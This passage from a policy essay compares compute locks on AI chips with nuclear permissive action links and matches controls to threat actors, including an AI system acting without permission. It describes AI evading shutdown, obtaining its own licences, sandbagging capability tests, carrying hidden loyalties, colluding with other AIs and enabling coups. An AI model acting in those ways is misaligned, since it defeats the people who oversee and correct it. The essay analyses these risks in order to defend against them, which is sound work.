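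Someone refused a licence may also be able to spread training across many sites. Developers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on several continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari reports that it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones. If they can, a developer could divide a large job among many smaller data centres, and a rule that applies only to large clusters would miss it.

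Renting chips creates a similar gap, because a chip can be in its licensed location while a customer in another country uses it over the internet. IANS reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access in November 2026 because data centres in third countries could otherwise sell computing services to customers who cannot buy the chips. A location check does not address this gap, but a signed licence could if the issuer knew who the customer was.

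Chips that have already been sold would be the hardest to lock. The United States owned the weapons it wanted to lock and could order its own forces to refit them, yet the early mechanical locks were still common two decades later. Nvidia's customers own their chips, and a software update cannot add a tamper-proof case or new circuits. Smugglers have also taken some chips beyond the reach of American inspectors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers with the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

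Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register powerful chips that lack the new protection and watch for secret stockpiles. They accept that criminals and others could probably still obtain small numbers of unregistered chips, but they think the most powerful models could still be controlled because they need far more computing. That is plausible for training, at least while it requires large clusters, but a few chips may be enough to run or adapt a stolen model.

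### AI as a threat to the locks

Unlike bombs, AI models can now help people attack computer systems, including those that control the locks, and can attack such systems themselves. This is a reason to keep signing keys off ordinary company networks, where one successful intrusion could let an attacker issue valid licences for thousands of chips.

The intruder might also be the AI model running on the chips. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions could manipulate a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computers. A model might also try to obtain licences for itself. A separate guarantee processor would help, because the model would not control the hardware that checks the licence. The model could still try to influence the people who approve renewals. Chandra and colleagues consider this the main unsolved problem in their voting scheme,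 and it could affect any keyholder who relies on an AI model's past behavior or self-reports.

Cryptography is another possible weak point. Petrie's small security blocks would check signatures with a method called ECDSA. According to Ansari, Petrie lists cryptographic weaknesses, including the long-term threat from quantum computers, among the ways to attack the blocks. If an AI model found a flaw in ECDSA, an attacker might be able to forge licences.

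Petrie's blocks have their public keys and signature checks fixed in the circuits, so replacing a weak signature method would mean replacing the chips, whereas a website can do it with a software update. Designers could choose a method that resists quantum computers from the start, but any extra circuitry it needed would take up space in blocks that may already be too small. A guarantee processor has more room and can accept new firmware, but its designers would have to keep an attacker from using that update process to remove the lock.

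## Choosing a compute lock for each threat actor

As with a permissive action link (PAL), how much a compute lock helps depends on what a threat actor already has access to and what it still lacks. Someone who steals a truckload of chips has the hardware but not the permission to run it. The chief executive of the company that owns the chips may be the person who grants that permission. Stealing a signing key or persuading a keyholder to approve a licence also defeats the lock without breaking it.

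The table applies this test to six threat actors.

| Threat actor | Nearest nuclear counterpart | What it already controls | Control that answers it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of chips | Thief or terrorist with a stolen weapon | The chips, and time to work on them | Licences that expire, on chips that resist tampering | Older chips without locks; small jobs finished before the licence expires |
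| State hosting another country's data centre | NATO host government; Ukraine after 1991 | The site, its electricity, the police and perhaps the staff | Licences signed abroad, tamper protection and encrypted models | The state can close the site or keep the hardware |
| Rogue employee | Launch officer acting without an order | Passwords, inside knowledge and some computing time | A second approval from outside the employee's team | Misuse hidden inside an approved job |
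| Company's leaders | Commander who has the codes | The chips, the staff and the company's own approvals | Keys held outside the company, with audits | Misuse of models that the keyholders approved |
| Head of government | President with sole launch authority | The armed forces, the police and many appointments | Keyholders whom the leader cannot dismiss or coerce | Emergency powers, and friendly replacements for keyholders |
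| AI system acting without permission | None | Its assigned computing time, passwords and software tools | Licence checks on separate hardware, and human approval | Persuading keyholders, hacking the issuer or moving to unlocked chips |

### Thieves, host states and employees

A compute lock works best against thieves. Stealing more chips does not help a thief get the private key that signs licences, and the issuer can refuse to renew licences for chips it knows are missing. Ansari also describes "region locking", which disables a chip that cannot prove where it is. Few buyers want hardware that will stop working in a month, so both measures reduce the resale value of stolen chips.

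A thief could still collect chips without locks and spread a large training job among them. To make this harder, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends that owners register any cluster above a set limit on computing speed, memory or both. A memory limit would presumably catch a group that used many slower chips to stay below the limit on speed.

A host state is harder to stop. Suppose an American company builds a data centre in a friendly country, and a new government there seizes it. No lock can prevent that government from cutting the electricity, as Turkey did at Incirlik in 2016. But to use the chips for its own purposes, it must either get licences from an issuer outside its borders or have its engineers defeat the locks.

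Like Ukraine in the 1990s, the host state could keep the hardware for as long as it liked. But delay would hurt the host state more, because chips lose value much faster than warheads. Ansari reports that the computing used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a cluster just large enough to train a leading model when the state seized it would supply only a sixteenth of the computing needed to train one two years later. A lock that held for two years might therefore be good enough against a state that wanted to train its own advanced models.

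That lock would not be enough if the state wanted a finished model that was already in the building. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training so that nobody can run the model without a decryption key. A government that seized the storage would get only encrypted weights. However, if the data centre was serving customers when the troops arrived, its chips would already be able to decrypt the model, so the protection would depend on their tamper-proof cases.

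A PAL gives the host of an American bomb no physical veto over its use. A compute lock could protect a host government's interests by requiring signatures from both the owner's government and the host's before a very large job could run. This would restore the mutual veto of the old dual-key missiles, and it might make foreign governments more willing to accept locked chips. The drawback for the owner is that the host could stop lawful work without cutting the power.

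A rogue employee has less physical control than a host state but knows more about the company's systems. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden loyalties and other sabotage in AI models, treats employees as a separate threat but notes that foreign intelligence services may recruit them. It rates states as the most likely attackers of this kind. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested. The allegation may be wrong, but a company whose models interest foreign governments has to plan for spies.

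The nuclear approach adapts well to preventing large unauthorized jobs. After 1977, a launch crew could not enable its missiles without a code from outside, and a compute lock could likewise require a signature from outside the team before an employee starts a large training run. Smaller abuses are harder to stop. An employee entitled to use 1,000 chips for research might use them for something else or alter the data for an approved training run, and catching this requires people to inspect the work itself.

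### How a few people might seize power

Company leaders and heads of government can misuse AI on a much larger scale. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a state. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

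Their argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and either group may refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems would no longer need their consent. The danger is greatest if the systems openly obey one person, if they are secretly loyal to someone, or if only a few people can use the most capable ones.

A plotter might not need to control most of a country's forces. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that a military coup succeeds by convincing everyone that it has already succeeded. Few officers want to fight their colleagues, so most join whichever side seems to be winning. Davidson thought it might be enough for 10 percent of an automated army to be secretly loyal to the plotter, if the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional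 crisis.

Forethought illustrates the danger with several invented scenarios. In one, the head of a national AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty into every later system, including the ones that run the army's drones and tanks, and eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House. In another, a president and a few senior officials have sole access to the best hacking systems. When the legislature resists him, the president uses them to take over military robots and impose martial law. In a third, a company automates its own research and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the company manufactures an army of tiny drones.

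These stories depend on AI far more capable than anything available when they were written, and most also require armed forces that have replaced many soldiers with machines. Anthropic, however, has already restricted access to a powerful model. In 2026 it limited Claude Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities, to its own staff and selected outside organizations, mainly so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. This was a sensible precaution against criminals, but it left the company's leaders to decide who could use the model.

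### Company leaders and heads of government

If a company issues its own licences, its leaders are in much the same position as General Power at Strategic Air Command, because the lock restrains only the people below them. Moving the signing keys outside the company would stop the leaders from secretly assigning thousands of chips to a private project, because the chips would not run it without a licence that someone else had signed.

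Outside keys would be less effective against a hidden loyalty that the leaders slipped into an approved training run, because the keyholders would see a job of the expected size and approve it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges the same limit for model locking, which deters theft but doesn't stop the company that trained a model from misusing it. It suggests requiring several parties to decrypt a model jointly. That would give outsiders a say in the model's release, but after agreeing to let the company run the model, they would still have to monitor how the company used it.

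Forethought recommends dividing the stages of development among different teams and having several people review all the code. Auditors would examine the finished model, its training data and, ideally, the code behind it. The company would record a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ended, store copies in several safe places, and regularly check that the weights matched the fingerprint. This would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty inserted during training. A lock could support these measures by withholding the licence to run a model until the auditors had signed for that exact fingerprint.

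Researchers disagree about how likely company leaders are to seize power without a government's help. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage. The police and the army might then depend entirely on one company's systems to protect them from those same systems. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would keep the chief executive from secretly changing that training, and a third party would verify compliance. One reader replied that the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalize the companies.

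*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, also considers governments the greater danger. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, because a government can usually see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The writer says the numbers are partly guesses, but the reason for the lower figure is a good one as long as the government can still act in time, which Cotra argues it might not be able to do.

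A head of government is like the president in the nuclear system, who doesn't have the codes but commands the officers who do. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the executive branch might be able to use the Defense Production Act to bring the most advanced AI development into one project under its control. The act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". If that happened, keys held by the companies would offer little protection against the president.

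The remaining candidates are institutions in other countries and people the leader cannot dismiss, such as judges and legislators from other parties. Forethought wants several branches of government, and ideally allied nations, to oversee any centralized project. A key held in a foreign capital would be the hardest for a president to seize. It would also let a foreign government halt a national project, which few countries would accept without a similar veto in return.

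Leaders might also corrupt the selection of keyholders. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader imagined "a cynical world" in which leaders respond to the danger of a coup by appointing their own allies to supervise AI companies. The reader offered this only as food for thought, but the weakness is real, because a president who could name three new keyholders during an emergency could have the lock opened without breaking it.

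Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that they would still help. Some leaders would try to seize power only if it were easy, and removing a well-established safeguard takes time and alerts opponents. This argument is persuasive about opportunistic leaders. Against a leader who has already decided to seize power, a lock mostly provides warning, which is useful only if courts, legislators or officers can still act on it.

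### An AI system as the threat actor

The nuclear record has no equivalent of an AI system that acts without permission, because a bomb does not try to find the code that unlocks it. An AI system might already have passwords, software tools and some computing time, but lack permission to use more.

A lock could stop training before it produced such a system. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require regular tests of a model's abilities during training and halt the training once the model exceeded a set level. They could also block especially risky types of model above a low compute limit. The tests would have to be hard to cheat. Forethought warns that people could instruct a secretly loyal model to deliberately do badly on them, and a model with its own reasons to hide its abilities might do the same.

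*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) proposes that the United States treat a model in use like an employee with a security clearance. It recommends adapting the government's existing measures for people, which include common standards for granting access, continuous vetting, monitoring of activity on classified networks, and early intervention when someone seems likely to cause harm. These measures resemble the screening that accompanies the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

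The two-person rule works poorly if both "people" are AI systems. The Fletcher committee doubted that two Minuteman officers sharing a small room would decide independently, and two copies of the same model are surely more alike than two officers. The copies will tend to make the same mistake on the same request, so the second may add almost no protection.

Using models from different developers would help, though perhaps not enough. Cotra suggests that even American and Chinese military AI systems with different goals might cooperate against their human governments if both were badly misaligned. At least one approval should therefore come from a person who can understand the request without AI advice. Such people will be harder to find as requests become more technical.

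### Counting the keys

Spreading approval among several keyholders can protect against more than one of these threat actors, but only if the total number of keys and the number required are chosen well. Suppose a lock has *n* keys and any *k* of them can open it. The lock stops a group that controls *a* keys only if *a* is less than *k*. Authorized use remains possible only if no more than *n* − *k* keyholders refuse, are dead or unreachable, or are locked out of their own computers.

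A compute lock might require three of five keys to authorize a large training run. The company's chief executive, its head of security, a regulator, a defense official and an outside auditor each hold one. The company's two keys are not enough to open the lock. But if the auditor depends on the company's fees and will sign whatever it asks, the company's leaders control three keys and can unlock the chips alone.

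Now suppose the auditor is truly independent. The company and the government have two keys each, so neither can open the lock alone, but together they have one more than the three they need. This combination matters because the post by nonplus ranks a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company as one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. They might not even need to agree if the government could legally compel the company to sign.

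Requiring all five keys would block the company and the government even if they acted together, because they would still need the auditor's key. It would also let any keyholder stop lawful use by refusing to take part or by losing a key.

Adding keyholders can ease this conflict. Blocking a group that holds *a* keys requires *k* to be at least *a* + 1, and tolerating *r* refusals requires *n* to be at least *k* + *r*. A lock that does both therefore needs at least *a* + *r* + 1 keys. If the company and the government hold four keys between them and the designers want to tolerate two refusals, they need seven keys, with five required to open the lock.

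Adding keyholders also adds people who can be bribed or threatened. The next table assumes that the company and the government hold two keys each and act together, and that each other keyholder independently has a 10 percent chance of giving in to them.

| Approvals required | Refusals that lawful use survives | Chance that the company and the government together open the lock |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 100% |
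| 4 of 5 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 10% |
| 5 of 6 | 1 | 19% |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 27% |
| 6 of 7 | 1 | 2.8% |

With seven keyholders instead of six, designers can require six approvals and still tolerate one refusal, and the chance of a successful plot falls from 19 percent to 2.8 percent. This reduction depends on the three outsiders being independent of one another. If one minister appoints all three, or one law firm advises them, the plotters may need to win over only one person.

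Designers should therefore count how many different people control the keys. China's launch arrangement, as Wellerstein described it, required the heads of two committees, but the same man headed both. The process for replacing keyholders also needs protection. If six people must approve a training run but three can change the list of keyholders, those three can appoint allies as keyholders and then open the lock. Changing the list should require at least as many approvals as opening the lock, and preferably a waiting period.

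### Design lessons

Designers should name the threat actor before choosing the lock. According to the White House memorandum of 1962, Wiesner did not design his review around any one of the four aims he gave Kennedy. This was reasonable given the request for speed, but it led Kennedy to buy locks that worked best against a lone disturbed person, when the original worry was that allied troops might seize a weapon. AI policymakers could make a similar mistake by treating location checks as protection against a company's leaders. These checks help to find smuggled chips, but they don't limit what leaders can do with chips that are where they should be.

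The key must then be somewhere the threat actor cannot reach. Rebels at a Jupiter site could have captured the American key along with its custodian, and until 1977 Minuteman crews had everything they needed to enable their missiles. Distance alone does not protect a compute lock's signing key. A chief executive can still reach a key in a distant vault if the guard works for the company, and so can a president with the power to dismiss the official who controls it.

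People outside the organization that operates the lock also need to check that it is switched on. McNamara did not know about the eight zeros, and officials wrongly assured Senator Symington's committee that PALs were in use all over the world. A data centre inspector could check directly by choosing chips at random, giving them expired licences and seeing whether they stopped. If 100 of 10,000 chips had a secret bypass, a test of 300 would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. At $2 per chip-hour, an hour's test would cost $600 in lost computing. The operator must not know in advance which chips the inspector will choose, or it could prepare them.

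Hardware that a threat actor can seize needs physical protection, which is why the designers of later PALs made weapons disable themselves when tampered with. The same reasoning favors tamper-proof cases for chips that a thief or a host state might take. It also applies to a company's leaders, who already have the chips. Against a rogue employee who works only through a keyboard, the money would be better spent on approvals and monitoring.

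A lock also needs regular review because threat actors and their capabilities change. PALs were first designed against allied armies, and within 15 years officials were worrying about terrorists, yet in 1981 mechanical locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe. The Air Force did better with Rivet Save, when it put a working code on the Minuteman missiles at about the same time as it weakened the two-person rule.

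Compute limits can go out of date much faster than this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10²⁶. If the largest training runs keep doubling every six months, a tenfold increase covers only about 20 months of growth. The review should also consider lowering the limit, since better methods may let developers reach a dangerous ability with less computing. A limit that rose automatically with the largest runs would miss these smaller ones.

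### Objections to matching locks to threat actors

One lock can work against several threat actors, so choosing a lock separately for each may seem wasteful. The history of nuclear locks partly supports this objection. In a letter about the 1962 program, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy recalled that its subcommittee had recommended electronic devices to improve both custody and command and control. The code that would have stopped a rogue Minuteman crew would also have stopped terrorists who captured the crew's equipment. For AI, *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post by Davidson and colleagues, describes the threat models for a coup by people and a takeover by AI systems as quite similar. Measures against hidden loyalties might well help with both.

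Sharing the hardware makes sense because the same chip, tamper-proof case and signature check could serve against all six threat actors, while building six different mechanisms would be expensive and create more places for faults. The locks need to differ mainly in who holds the keys. In Europe in the 1960s, an identical PAL could stop a pilot, a custodian or a regional commander, depending on which headquarters kept the code.

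A lock that works well against one threat actor can strengthen another, and no single lock can remove this conflict. Suppose the United States gives one government department the power to switch off exported chips. This would work very well against a smuggler or a hostile host state, but it would also give a president who controls the department a way to threaten companies and foreign governments. A designer who never considered the president as a threat actor would miss this risk.

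Another objection is that nobody can foresee the threat actors. The Soviet general staff was almost certainly not planning for an independent Ukraine when it put codes on its missiles. People who design compute locks today may be just as wrong about the 2030s, especially about what AI systems will be able to do.

It is better to describe threat actors by what they can reach than by who they are. The Soviet codes restrained Ukraine because it had the missiles but not the codes. A disobedient missile unit would have been in the same position. A lock that works against anyone who has the chips but not the signing key will also work against many people its designers never imagined. This approach is less useful for a threat actor with a new kind of reach, such as an AI system that can influence all the keyholders at once.

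Designers can prepare for some of these surprises by making the keyholders, limits and signature method replaceable, just as the armed forces can recode a weapon. But each replaceable part gives an attacker another target, and a lock whose rules are easy to change offers little protection against the people entitled to change them. Tightening a rule could require fewer approvals than loosening it. Keyholders could then respond quickly to a new danger, although a hostile minority might use the same power to stop lawful work.
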